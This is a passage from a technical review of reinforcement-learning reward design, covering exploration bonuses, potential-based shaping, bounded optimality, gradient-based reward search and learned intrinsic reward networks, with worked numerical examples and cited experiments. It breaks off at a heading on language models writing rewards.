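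The difference between the bonuses is much clearer in the Wumpus task. A bonus that counts tries rewards any action the agent has rarely taken, including turning on the spot, which teaches it nothing. When Sorg and colleagues made the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe, useless actions like this. The best bonus size was only slightly above the penalty for a step, and it barely changed the agent's behaviour. The bonus for spread of belief is zero for turning, because turning has the same effect in every possible cave. It is high for squares where the agent is unsure whether there is a pit, but the expected loss from dying deters the agent from entering the most dangerous ones.

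BOSS did worst because it plans for whichever possible world offers the most reward. It therefore assumes the Wumpus is straight ahead and shoots on its first move.

The most successful agent sometimes spent extra steps locating a few more pits after it had worked out where the Wumpus was, which a Bayes-optimal learner would not do. The information was no longer useful, but the agent still got a reward for it. Sorg and colleagues did not run a Bayes-optimal learner in the cave, so we can't tell from these results how much the extra steps lowered the agent's score, or how far 0.508 is from the best possible score.

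### The size of the bonus

In both tests, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best bonus size instead of using the one from their theorem, as they had searched for the best rewards in the foraging worlds. In the Wumpus cave they tried 45 sizes between 0 and 1 for each type of bonus, and $\beta_T = 0.24$ worked best for the bonus based on the spread of belief.

The theorem's values are far larger. For a world with five states and two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.1$, its formula gives a $\beta_T$ of about 2,000, although no reward in that world can exceed 1. With separate priors and $\epsilon = 1$, the agent would have to try each action in each state roughly 650 billion times before that action counted as known in the proof. Kolter and Ng found a similar mismatch in their version of the Chain, where their theorem requires $\beta = 2 \times 6^2 = 72$ but 2.5 worked best.

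The proofs require such large bonuses because they have to cover nearly every error in nearly every world, using inequalities that hold for any distribution. The designer only wants a high average score in the worlds the agent will meet. An optimal reward problem therefore remains, but it is much smaller, because the mathematics fixes the shape of the reward and leaves only one or two numbers to search for. The right shape also makes this search easier, as in the Wumpus cave, where the bonus for spread of belief did well over a wide range of sizes.

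The prior also matters. Kolter and Ng found that their agent did worse on the Chain when they gave it strong but wrong expectations. A confident prior shrinks the bonus from the start, so the agent has little incentive to test its wrong model.

### Better bonuses, and learning to explore without one

Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, also plan with an average model but change how the bonus enters the reward. Adding a bonus to an estimated reward is risky when the estimate is itself unreliable. They take a weighted average instead:

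$$r = (1 - p)\,\hat{r} + p\,u, \qquad p = \frac{u}{u_{\max}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the estimated reward, $u$ is the agent's uncertainty and $u_{\max}$ is its maximum uncertainty. Suppose that $u_{\max} = 1$ and that two actions both have $u = 0.8$, with estimated rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 based on hardly any experience. Adding $u$ as a bonus gives 1.7 and 0.9, so the agent strongly prefers the action that happened to look good. The weighted average gives 0.82 and 0.66, so the unreliable estimates matter much less. As the agent becomes more certain, $p$ falls towards zero and the weighted average approaches the estimated reward.

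Ma and Lee proved that when the required accuracy is high, no method can guarantee fewer poor steps than theirs, apart from logarithmic factors. If the number of states doubles, their bound roughly doubles, while the 2010 bound of Sorg and colleagues for separate priors grows about 32-fold. The designer still has to supply a scaling factor for the uncertainty.

In other recent work, agents get no bonus and learn to explore because exploring earns more reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to play three-armed slot machines for reward alone. The arms kept the same odds for 30 pulls on average and then changed. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the trained agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method. When the odds changed after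 every pull, its score fell to 0.04, because nothing it learned from one pull helped with the next. Its score also fell to about zero when it could remember only the last 32 tokens of its history (the small units in which the model reads its past actions and rewards).

The first of these results fits the two-armed example, in which exploring is worthless on the last pull. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*. They score a policy by its expected best result over several tries, and find that agents trained on this score explore without a bonus. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) applies training across many tasks to language models, which learn to gather information early in a new task and use it later.

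Training on many similar tasks has given these agents habits that approximate the solution to the Bayes-optimal equation, so the heavy computation happens before they act. But their exploration isn't always driven by the later value of information. Rentschler and Roberts also trained agents to care only about the current round, which should have removed any reason to gather information for later. In a grid world with longer rounds, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. On the slot machines, the score hardly changed. They attribute this to the agent choosing almost at random when it knows little and more consistently as evidence builds up.

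## Why not improve the agent, or use rewards that leave its goal unchanged?

If an agent does badly with the objective reward, its designer can try potential-based shaping, which adds rewards in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Shaping is safer than an arbitrary new reward, and for some agents it is just as good, but it cannot help a planner whose model stays wrong. The designer can also improve the agent, for instance by making it plan more deeply. This tends to work better than changing the reward when there is plenty of computing time for each decision. When time is short, using some of it to find a better reward can be worthwhile.

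### Extra rewards that cancel out

Adding rewards by hand is risky. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and rewarded it for moving in the right direction. They did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) also recounts how a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

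Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is meant to reflect how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose an agent walks from a hut over a bridge to a pond, where it earns 10 and the episode ends. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potentials be 9 at the hut, 10 at the bridge and 0 at the pond. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

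$$[\gamma\Phi(\text{bridge}) - \Phi(\text{hut})] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(\text{pond}) - \Phi(\text{bridge})] = \gamma^2\Phi(\text{pond}) - \Phi(\text{hut}) = -9.$$

The bridge's potential cancels because the agent gains it on arriving and loses it on leaving. If the agent goes back from the bridge to the hut and sets out again, its extra rewards are 0, −1.9, 0 and −10, and their discounted total is still −9. The extra rewards have the same discounted total on every route from the hut to the pond, so they can't change which route is best.

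The potential has to be zero wherever an episode can end. Otherwise the final state's potential remains in the agent's total reward, and the agent may prefer an ending with a high potential to one that the designer values more.

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some world. The guarantee for shaping is therefore stronger in one respect than the one for an optimal reward, which holds only in the world where the designer searched for that reward. In Metoyer's grid worlds, agents learned to exploit a new action that reset their internal needs. With a potential-based reward, they could have gained nothing in the long run by repeating that action.

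The potentials in the example are the true values of the states, so the shaped reward for each correct step is 0 (on the last step, the 10 for arriving minus 10). Staying at the hut gives −0.9 and turning back at the bridge gives −1.9, so an agent that looks only one step ahead can act perfectly. But a designer who knows the true value of every state has already solved the agent's problem.

### The same thing as a different starting table

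For many learners, shaping has the same effect as a different set of starting estimates. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, compares two Q-learners. One gets the shaping rewards. The other gets none, but each entry in its table starts higher by $\Phi(s)$. The error that the first learner corrects after each step is

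$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\max_{a'}\bigl[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\bigr] - \bigl[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary Q-learning error for the second learner, whose table has entries $Q + \Phi$. Given the same experiences, both tables therefore change by the same amounts. The learners also choose actions the same way, because $\Phi(s)$ adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, and the usual methods of choosing depend only on the differences between those values.

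The small constant penalty that makes a Q-learner explore is a case of shaping. If every state has a potential of 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, shaping adds 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05 to the reward for each move. This is why subtracting 0.05 from every reward had the same effect as raising every starting estimate by 5.

Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table-based learner should set the table's initial estimates directly and leave the rewards alone. A badly chosen potential has the same effect as initial estimates that are too low, and the learner may then take exponentially long to find the goal for the first time.

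Learning can be slow even with the ideal potential if the table starts with the wrong values, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in a 25-by-25 grid. In the walk to the pond, for example, correct steps are worth 0 and all others less. If every entry starts at +1, even a correct step lowers its entry, so the agent tries all the alternatives. If every entry starts at −0.5, the first correct step raises its entry above the others, and the agent keeps choosing that step.

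The equivalence covers Q-learning and its close relatives, but not planners, which have no starting table to fill in. With continuous states, a designer may also be able to write a potential that the learner's own estimates cannot represent. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, and cites proofs that shaping speeds up learners that build a model. But *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, shaping does not change the average update and can make individual updates noisier.

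### What shaping cannot repair

Sorg objects that shaping's guarantee does not take the agent into account. Shaping preserves the best policy, but this is of little use to an agent that will never reach that policy. If shaping only changes the starting estimates, its effect also fades as experience replaces them. The fading matters less for an agent with a short lifetime, which may end before the effect is gone.

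The objection is strongest for agents with a permanently wrong model. For the agent that could not see the worm and planned without a depth limit, the best plan under its model was to step in and out of the corridor end where it had once found food. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues holds in every world, including the imaginary one in the agent's model, so that plan would still have looked best whatever potentials the designer gave the squares. The inverse-recency reward helped because it changed which plan looked best. Similarly, no potential could have kept the agent out of the dark room it expected to cross.

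For a planner with a limited depth, shaping does help, and Sorg worked out exactly how. Suppose the planner looks $H$ steps ahead and the designer adds shaping rewards with a potential $L$. The total for a plan is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\bigl[R_O + \gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)\bigr] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t R_O + \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every plan, since they all start from the present state. The planner therefore ranks plans as if it added each plan's total objective reward to a score for the state where the plan ends. Chess programs have worked this way since Claude Shannon proposed it in 1950. They search a few moves ahead and score the final positions, for instance by counting pieces. A chess program that gains points for taking a queen and loses them when its opponent takes its queen is using the safe, potential-based version of the bonus for captures.

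Some planners need only end-point scores. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) points out that if a planner weighs every possible outcome correctly up to a fixed depth, its only fault is that it stops too soon. Scoring each end point with its true value corrects this completely, so no other reward can do better. This applies to the planner in the corridors with a visible worm, once it has learned the map. The inverse-recency reward made that agent eat more, but the right potential would have done at least as well without changing its goal. The advantage of inverse recency is that the designer doesn't need to know the value of any state.

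Other planners make mistakes before they reach the end points, and an unrestricted reward can help them more than shaping can. Shaping adds the same amount to any two plans with the same start and end, even if they pass through different states in between. An unrestricted reward can favour one of the plans, which is useful if the planner has misjudged those intermediate states.

### Marble mazes and Othello

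Sorg tested this in Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits and the start and goal in opposite corners. Reaching the goal scores 1, and falling into a pit sends the agent back to the start. A fifth of all moves fail and carry the agent sideways, so a step past a pit has a 10% chance of ending in it.

The first planner, Sparse Sampling, saves computation by drawing a few random outcomes for each action, two in Sorg's version, instead of considering them all. If a step past a pit has a 10% chance of going wrong, both draws miss the danger 81% of the time, so the step usually looks safe. The planner then picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions whose estimates are too high by luck. These errors arise at every level of the search and build up with depth.

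Sorg compared potentials, which have one number per state, to unrestricted rewards, which have a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. A gradient method adjusted both while the agent acted in its maze. The unrestricted rewards did better at each planning depth from one to four. Looking further ahead could even harm an agent that used end-point scores. When those scores were the true values of the end points, the agent did better at a depth of one than at three.

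The second planner, UCT, tries many sequences of moves and returns more often to the promising ones. Poor moves in its early attempts lower its estimate of a good route's value. Sorg removed the random slips from the maze so that this underestimate was the main source of error besides limited depth. UCT tried 100 sequences per decision, each up to 15 steps long. Unrestricted rewards brought it close to the best possible behaviour at every depth, while end-point scores helped less as the depth increased.

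These mazes favour the unrestricted reward for a reason that has little to do with planning errors. The unrestricted reward has many more adjustable numbers than the potential, and each agent stays in one maze while a method tunes them, so the reward could end up storing the route through that maze.

The test in the board game Othello is fairer, because both kinds of reward used the same 64 weights, one per square, to compute a weighted count of the pieces, with +1 for each black piece and −1 for each white one. The unrestricted reward gave Black this count after every move in the search, while the shaping version in effect gave it only once, at the end. Black learned over 50,000 games against a fixed White opponent that used UCT with the objective reward and looked equally far ahead. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, and Black started at about 0.5.

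| Moves looked ahead | Unrestricted reward compared with end-point scores |
|---|---|
| 2 | No better |
| 16 | Better than every set of end-point scores tested |
| 32 | No significant difference between the best of each |

Sorg expected the first result, since errors can't build up much in two moves. For the third result, Sorg suggests that 100 lines are too few to explore 32 moves, so the estimates are too poor for either method to correct. The two methods may also differ less when the description of the board is so simple.

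Sorg also tested two of the trained agents against the opponent that looked two moves ahead. The agent with the unrestricted reward and a depth of 16 scored about 0.94. An agent with a depth of two, which used end-point scores learned from a million games of self-play, scored 0.88. These agents differed in depth as well as reward, so the matches at a depth of 16 are better evidence. In Othello, the results at only one of the three depths support going beyond shaping.

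### Curiosity rewards that the agent has to pay back

Some researchers have gone in the opposite direction and turned curiosity rewards into shaping rewards, so that agents cannot exploit them. Forbes and colleagues do this with a simple piece of bookkeeping. The agent receives its curiosity rewards $F_0, F_1, \ldots$ as usual until the last of the episode's $N$ steps, when it receives

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

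instead. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent earns curiosity rewards of 1 and 0.5 in a three-step episode, it pays back 1.79 at the end. The discounted total is 1 + 0.45 − 0.81 × 1.79 = 0. The best policy stays the same as long as the curiosity rewards do not depend on what the agent does later, which is true of most of them.

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a reward of 1 on the first step leads to a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. Forbes and colleagues note that an agent may at first learn to regard the late parts of an episode as bad, which is unhelpful if it should explore them. They reduce the problem by subtracting the running average from each curiosity reward. They also prove that the deductions can come earlier, provided that the method offsets each reward exactly once and never before the agent receives it. In two grid worlds, DoorKey and Cliff Walking, the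 method kept agents from settling on a worse policy and in some cases sped up training.

Curiosity rewards that always cancel out can still help, because the agent takes a long time to learn that they cancel. Forbes and colleagues deliberately put the deduction at the end of the episode to make this hard to learn. An agent that foresaw the whole episode would ignore the rewards. Like an optimal reward, this method depends on the agent being limited, but it is designed for a limit that the agent will outgrow. It suits a learner that needs encouragement to explore unfamiliar places early on, but it would not suit the agent with the hidden worm, which must keep searching for as long as it lives.

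Gupta and colleagues use the optimal reward problem to protect the designer's aim in another way. Their method learns how to mix the objective reward with the designer's hints, and scores each mixture only by the objective reward that the trained agent earns. If a hint misleads the agent, the method can reduce its weight to zero. This allows more kinds of extra reward than shaping does, but the protection comes from trials instead of a proof that covers every possible world.

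### The best program for the machine

The other alternative is to forget about rewards and look for the best agent. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave this idea a precise form, called bounded optimality. The designer considers every program that can run on a given machine and picks the one with the highest expected score in the agent's environment. In the notation of the optimal reward problem,

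$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,U_{R_O}(h) \;\middle|\; h \sim M\langle G(\theta)\rangle\,\right],$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of programs the machine can run. The designer scores histories exactly as before, but searches over whole programs instead of rewards. The winning program need not learn, plan or have a reward. In the fishing world with a very short life, it might be a fixed list of moves to the worm corner followed by "eat".

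Russell and Subramanian argue that designers should want bounded optimality in practice, and that they can construct programs that provably have it. They suggest defining artificial intelligence as the study of bounded optimality, though they say this proposal may not last. Because strict bounded optimality is demanding, they add a weaker, asymptotic version that may be easier to work with.

Sorg accepts that the best program of any kind must do at least as well as the best program that maximises a reward, because every reward-maximising program that fits on the machine is one of the programs in $\Theta$. But Sorg argues that a designer who considers only reward-maximising agents loses nothing, since the right reward can make a suitable planner follow any policy. The earlier construction, which cancelled out the errors in a planner's model, already implies this. A simpler reward also works,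 giving 0 for the action that the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. A planner that looks at least one step ahead will then follow the policy exactly, whatever its model predicts. If the reward can depend on the agent's history, it can also determine how the agent explores and learns.

This result makes the framework general, but it could also make it empty. If every behaviour is the best one for some reward, explaining an agent's success by its reward rules nothing out. The reward of 0 and −1 is more a list of instructions than a goal, and the planner contributes nothing.

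The result also excludes the memory and computation needed to evaluate the reward function, which normally runs on the same machine as the rest of the agent. A reward that prescribes the right action after every possible history could take as much of both to evaluate as the best program takes to run. Sorg notes that a designer could move all of an agent's computation into its reward this way, and leaves accounting for this computation to future work.

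The framework is therefore informative only when the rewards are restricted, like the three weights for Dark Room, which could not encode a route. Sorg describes a range of rewards, from pure instructions to a reward for reaching the goal. Under the goal reward, the agent has to work out everything else, so its limits matter most. The more capable the agent, the closer its reward can be to a plain statement of the goal.

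Sorg argues that rewards should carry over to new worlds better than fixed instructions do, because a reward acts through the agent's model and the behaviour adapts when the model changes. This fits the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, in which rewards transferred better than policies.

### When the search for a reward has to pay its way

Most of the experiments described so far don't count the computing time spent searching for a reward. Bratman and colleagues tested whether guiding an agent with a different reward from the one used to evaluate it is still worthwhile if the search takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning.

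Their agent has two parts. An "actor" plans with whatever reward it has at the moment, and a "critic" changes that reward during the agent's life, guided by the objective reward. Some critics treat each candidate reward like an arm of a slot machine and try it for a while before judging it. Others adjust the weights by a gradient method. Bratman and colleagues say that the critic achieves "strong mitigation" at a time limit of $\tau$ per decision if

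$$\max_{\theta:\;\text{time}(CA_\theta)\,\le\,\tau} V(CA_\theta) \;>\; \max_{\theta:\;\text{time}(A_\theta)\,\le\,\tau} V(A_\theta).$$

Here $A_\theta$ is a conventional agent, $CA_\theta$ is the same agent with a critic, and $V$ is the expected objective return. The settings $\theta$ include things like planning depth. Each agent gets the best settings that fit within the limit, so the agent with a critic usually has to plan less.

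In the first test, a small grid had low-value food at the end of each corridor and a much better food that moved after each meal. The critic could combine rewards for inverse recency, for rarely tried actions and for closeness to the better food. Over 20,000 steps, the agent with a critic did better than the conventional agent when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. The conventional agent did better with more time, and it acted optimally at a planning depth of 11.

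Three further tests, with planners that sample possible futures, showed the same pattern when the planner was given a model:

| World | Model given to the planner | Critic paid off below about |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grid with pits | Correct | 8 milliseconds |
| Grid with dark rooms | Wrong | 2 milliseconds |
| Taxi (collect and deliver a passenger) | Correct | 4 milliseconds |

When agents had to learn their models in the two grids, the critic helped at every time limit tested, partly because its rewards encouraged exploration, which improved the model faster. In the taxi problem, a critic that looked for one reward to use throughout did poorly, because the agent needs one subgoal before it picks up the passenger and another afterwards. A critic that learned to switch rewards according to the situation did well, except when the planner had to learn its model at the same time.

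The most practical result came from Othello. At a search depth of 25 with 500 lines per decision, adding a critic nearly doubled the computing time. But given the same computing time, an agent with a critic and a smaller search played better than a conventional agent with a larger search.

So reward design can still win after the computation is counted, mainly when there is little time for each decision. However, the conventional agents were weaker than they needed to be. They planned with the objective reward alone, while the critics had useful ingredients, such as the distance to the food or the value of each square on the Othello board. An engineer could put the same ingredients into end-point scores, as Othello programmers routinely do. Bratman and colleagues did not include such an agent, so they showed that a learned reward beats deeper planning without these ingredients, but not whether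 it beats deeper planning with them. The comparison also leaves out the time that people spent choosing the ingredients.

The comparison is also stricter than some designers need, because each agent had to find its own reward during its lifetime. Bratman and colleagues point out that even a search that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile if the resulting reward stays in use for long enough. A designer who builds thousands of similar agents needs to run the search only once, while deeper planning takes extra computation at every decision of every agent.

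## How are good agent rewards found, and do they help large learning systems?

The first researchers to look for optimal rewards tested every candidate on a list. Later researchers found ways to improve a reward gradually, and language models can now write rewards as computer programs. These methods have helped neural networks play video games and control simulated robots. The theory predicts that the benefit of a well-designed reward shrinks as the learner gets stronger. Small planning agents show this pattern, but nobody appears to have tested it properly on neural networks or language models.

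### Testing candidates one at a time

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as rewards gain adjustable numbers. If each number can take ten values, a reward with twelve numbers has a trillion versions.

Genetic programming avoids testing every candidate reward. It starts with random programs that calculate rewards, keeps the ones whose agents eat the most, and alters and combines them to make new programs. When Niekum let the programs use the agent's position as well as its hunger and thirst, the search fell behind at first but caught up by about the tenth generation.

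Researchers still find good rewards by testing candidates. Metoyer's 2026 search in the worlds of keys and doors adjusted twelve numbers and tested 240 candidate rewards. It took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, or roughly three billion steps. Metoyer then used the best reward found by the evolutionary algorithm on a new task. Agents learned better with it than with the task reward alone or with a standard novelty bonus, but only 4 of 20 learned to solve the task reliably, compared with all 20 when they were given a handmade reward for picking up keys and opening the locked door.

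Each of these trials scores one candidate without showing how to improve it. A *gradient* shows how by giving, for each adjustable number, the rate at which the designer's score would rise if that number increased slightly.

### Following the gradient through a planner

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed how a planning agent can estimate this gradient and improve its reward within a single lifetime. A planner uses a fixed calculation to turn its reward into behaviour, so the reward's weights indirectly determine the policy. Methods that improve a policy's parameters can therefore also improve these weights.

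The reward is a weighted sum of features, $R = \theta \cdot \phi$. The features $\phi$ might include eating and inverse recency, and $\theta$ holds their weights. On every step, the method does the following:

1. The agent plans to depth $d$ and computes a score $Q_d(o,a)$ for each action $a$, given its current observation $o$.
2. It picks an action at random, with probabilities that favour high scores: $\mu(a) = e^{\tau Q_d(o,a)} / \sum_b e^{\tau Q_d(o,b)}$. The larger $\tau$ is, the more consistently it picks the best-looking action.
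3. It calculates how each score depends on the weights:
$$\nabla Q_d(o,a) = \phi(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \hat{T}(o' \mid o,a)\,\nabla Q_{d-1}(o',b^*)$$
Here $b^*$ is the action that looks best after $o'$, and $\nabla Q_0 = \phi$.
4. It calculates how the probability of the chosen action depends on the weights:
$$\nabla \log \mu(a) = \tau\Bigl[\nabla Q_d(o,a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla Q_d(o,b)\Bigr]$$
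5. It adds this to a fading record of its recent choices, $z \leftarrow \beta z + \nabla\log\mu(a)$, and adjusts the weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,r_O\,z$, where $r_O$ is the objective reward it has just received.

In the third step, the agent adds up the features it expects to encounter if it follows its plan, discounting later ones. This calculation has the same form as planning, so the agent can do both at once.

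Suppose an agent at a junction can go left to a square it has just visited, or right to one it has not visited recently. The only feature is inverse recency, which is 0 for going left and 0.8 for going right, and its weight starts at zero. The agent considers only the immediate reward, so the two actions tie, and it happens to go right. With $\tau = 1$, the fourth step gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the agent eats a worm two actions later and $\beta$ is 0.9, the record of its choice has decayed to 0.9² × 0.4 = 0.324 (ignoring the choices in between). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight on inverse recency rises by about 0.03, and the agent becomes slightly more likely to visit squares it has not visited recently. If it had gone left before finding the worm, the weight would have fallen by the same amount.

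At a planning depth of zero, the agent ignores its model and chooses actions by immediate reward alone. The reward is then just a set of preferences among actions, and the method becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method. At greater depths, the agent's choices depend more on planning.

Sorg and colleagues tested the method in the corridors with a visible worm, in a version where a tenth of moves failed. At every planning depth from zero to five, agents that adjusted their reward ate more than agents that kept the objective reward. At a depth of six, enough to plan all the way to the next worm, there was again no difference.

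The choice of features involved a trade-off. A reward with a separate number for every observation and action could lead to the best possible behaviour at any depth. A reward with four weights, two of them on kinds of recency, reached that behaviour faster at depths of three to five but fell short of it at smaller depths.

The agents could also recover from a bad model. Sorg and colleagues gave some of them a fixed map with the inner walls missing. With a separate reward for each combination of observation and action, these agents eventually ate at the best possible rate, but they took more than ten times as long to learn. The agent that did not plan learned fastest because it did not use the wrong map.

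In Acrobot, a swinging-arm task, the agent had a perfect model but too little computation to plan a full swing. Adjusting the reward helped too, and an agent with a planning depth of six did better than one with a depth of zero.

The method provably converges, but typically only to a local optimum, which is a reward that no small change can improve. A very different reward might still be better.

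### A reward network inside the learner

Changing a planner's reward changes its behaviour immediately. Most modern agents instead store their policy in a neural network, and the reward affects their behaviour only gradually, through training. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents a way to adjust such an agent's reward while it learns.

Their agent has a policy network with parameters $\theta$ and a reward network with parameters $\eta$. The reward network produces an intrinsic reward $r_\eta$ for each action. The policy learns from both rewards, but the reward network learns from the objective reward alone:

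$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,G_{O+I}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$$\eta' = \eta + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta'} J_O\;\nabla_\eta \theta'$$

In the first update, $G_{O+I}$ is the discounted total of objective reward plus $\lambda$ times intrinsic reward from this step onwards. The update makes an action more likely if a high total followed it. In the second, $J_O$ is the expected objective return. By the chain rule, the effect of $\eta$ on this return is the effect of $\eta$ on the new policy, multiplied by the effect of the new policy on the return. The first of these factors is

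$$\nabla_\eta \theta' = \alpha\lambda\Bigl(\sum_{i \ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,\nabla_\eta r_\eta(s_i,a_i)\Bigr)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

In a one-step example, the agent goes left for an objective reward of 0 or right for 1, and its probability of going right is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Let $\eta$ be the intrinsic reward for going right, start $\theta$ and $\eta$ at 0, and set $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 1. The agent goes right, so $\theta$ rises to 0.5. A small increase in $\eta$ would have added half that amount to $\theta$, and expected objective return now rises at a rate of about 0.235 per unit of $\theta$. The second update therefore raises $\eta$ to 0.5 × 0.235, or about 0.12. The next time the agent goes right, it gets a reward of 1.12 instead of 1, so it learns a little faster.

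Judging the new policy properly would take another episode. To save data, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and correct for the difference between the two policies.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the method on 15 Atari video games, adding it to a standard learning algorithm called A2C. After 50 million steps, the agents with a reward network did better than ordinary A2C agents in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them. They also beat agents that got a constant bonus for staying alive, except in Space Invaders and Asterix. But these comparisons favour the reward network, because Zheng and colleagues tried up to 24 settings of their method on each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their default settings.

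A second test used five simulated robots, without tuning for each one. The robots received their objective reward only once every 20 steps, so it was hard to tell which movement had earned it. A reward network improved learning on four of the robots but made it worse on the four-legged Ant. In three cases, the policy learned about as well when it received only the intrinsic reward, so the reward network had evidently learned enough about the task to guide the policy on its own.

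This method can't help an agent that never earns any objective reward, because the second update then has nothing to work with. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a chain of states with a reward at one end to separate the problem of first reaching the reward from the problem of learning the route to it. With the objective reward alone, the agent learns only one more step of the route from each success, working backwards from the goal. With a learned reward, it can learn the whole route after a single success, but it needs a novelty bonus to reach that first success quickly. With both, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the size of the chain.

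Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) simplified the calculation in *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*. They adjust the intrinsic reward to reduce the angle between the direction in which it would push the policy and the direction in which the objective reward would. They report faster learning than earlier methods in five test worlds, including a version of Hungry-Thirsty.

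The simplification also makes a weakness of the 2018 method easier to see. Both methods account only for the effect of a single policy update, so they favour intrinsic rewards that push the policy where the objective reward would already push it, only sooner or more reliably. They cannot favour an exploratory episode whose benefits appear a hundred episodes later.

Gupta and colleagues instead judge a reward by the policy the learner eventually settles on. Their method also chooses the learner's discount factor and penalises high values. This favours rewards that give immediate feedback, since only those work well when the discount factor is low. They also prove that a suitable reward and discount factor can cancel a systematic error in the usual policy-gradient update. In principle, a reward can therefore make up for a flaw in a neural network's learning algorithm, as it can for a flaw in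 a planner's model.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues trained a reward network to increase an agent's objective return over a lifetime of many episodes. Each new agent started with a random policy and a random task, and learned only from the network's intrinsic reward.

The reward network kept its memory across all of an agent's episodes. The policy had no such memory, so it could benefit from earlier episodes only through training. Calculating the gradient through thousands of policy updates would have taken too much computation, so the researchers calculated it through a few updates at a time and trained another network to estimate the return from the rest of the lifetime.

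They used four small grid worlds:

| World | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal, in a new place each lifetime, that stays there for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Three objects with new values each lifetime: A from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, C from 0 to 0.5 | Trying A and C, avoiding B, then taking the better of A and C |
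| Key-Box | The same values, but in boxes that need a key, with everything in a new place each episode | Fetching the key first, although it is worth nothing itself |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C swap values every 250 episodes | Taking the better object, but less consistently just before a swap |

Random ABC shows why the whole lifetime matters. Suppose the agent takes one object per episode. C is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0, so an agent with only one episode should take C. But the better of the two is worth about 0.40 on average. Over four episodes, an agent that tries both and then sticks with the better one earns an expected 1.04, compared with 1.00 for one that always takes C, and the gap grows with more episodes. When Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network to increase the return of single episodes rather than whole lifetimes, it did worse in the three worlds with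 objects. A network that received only the current step as input did badly in all four worlds.

In Empty Rooms, agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the objective reward or a bonus based on visit counts. The count-based bonus kept agents exploring after they had found the goal, as did a bonus for events the agent predicted badly. The learned reward stopped encouraging exploration once agents had found the goal, because each lifetime had only one.

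This is better evidence than the Boxes world that curiosity can emerge from a search, because the network received a raw history of states, actions and rewards, with no measure of novelty. But the agents' worlds always contained something worth finding, so the experiment shows only that such worlds can produce a reward for curiosity.

Zheng and colleagues used Random ABC to test whether the reward worked for other kinds of agents. They had trained the reward network with actor-critic agents, which learn a policy along with estimates of future reward, but the reward also helped Q-learners, agents with reversed controls and agents that could move diagonally. It helped these agents because it depended on where the agent went, not on which action took it there. A rival method that transferred a policy with a memory did better when nothing changed, but poorly when the controls were reversed.

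However, none of these new agents was a much stronger learner. Each started with a random policy and no knowledge of how the worlds worked, and the reward made up for that ignorance. An agent that already knew the rules of Random ABC would benefit less from the reward.

### Language models as reward writers

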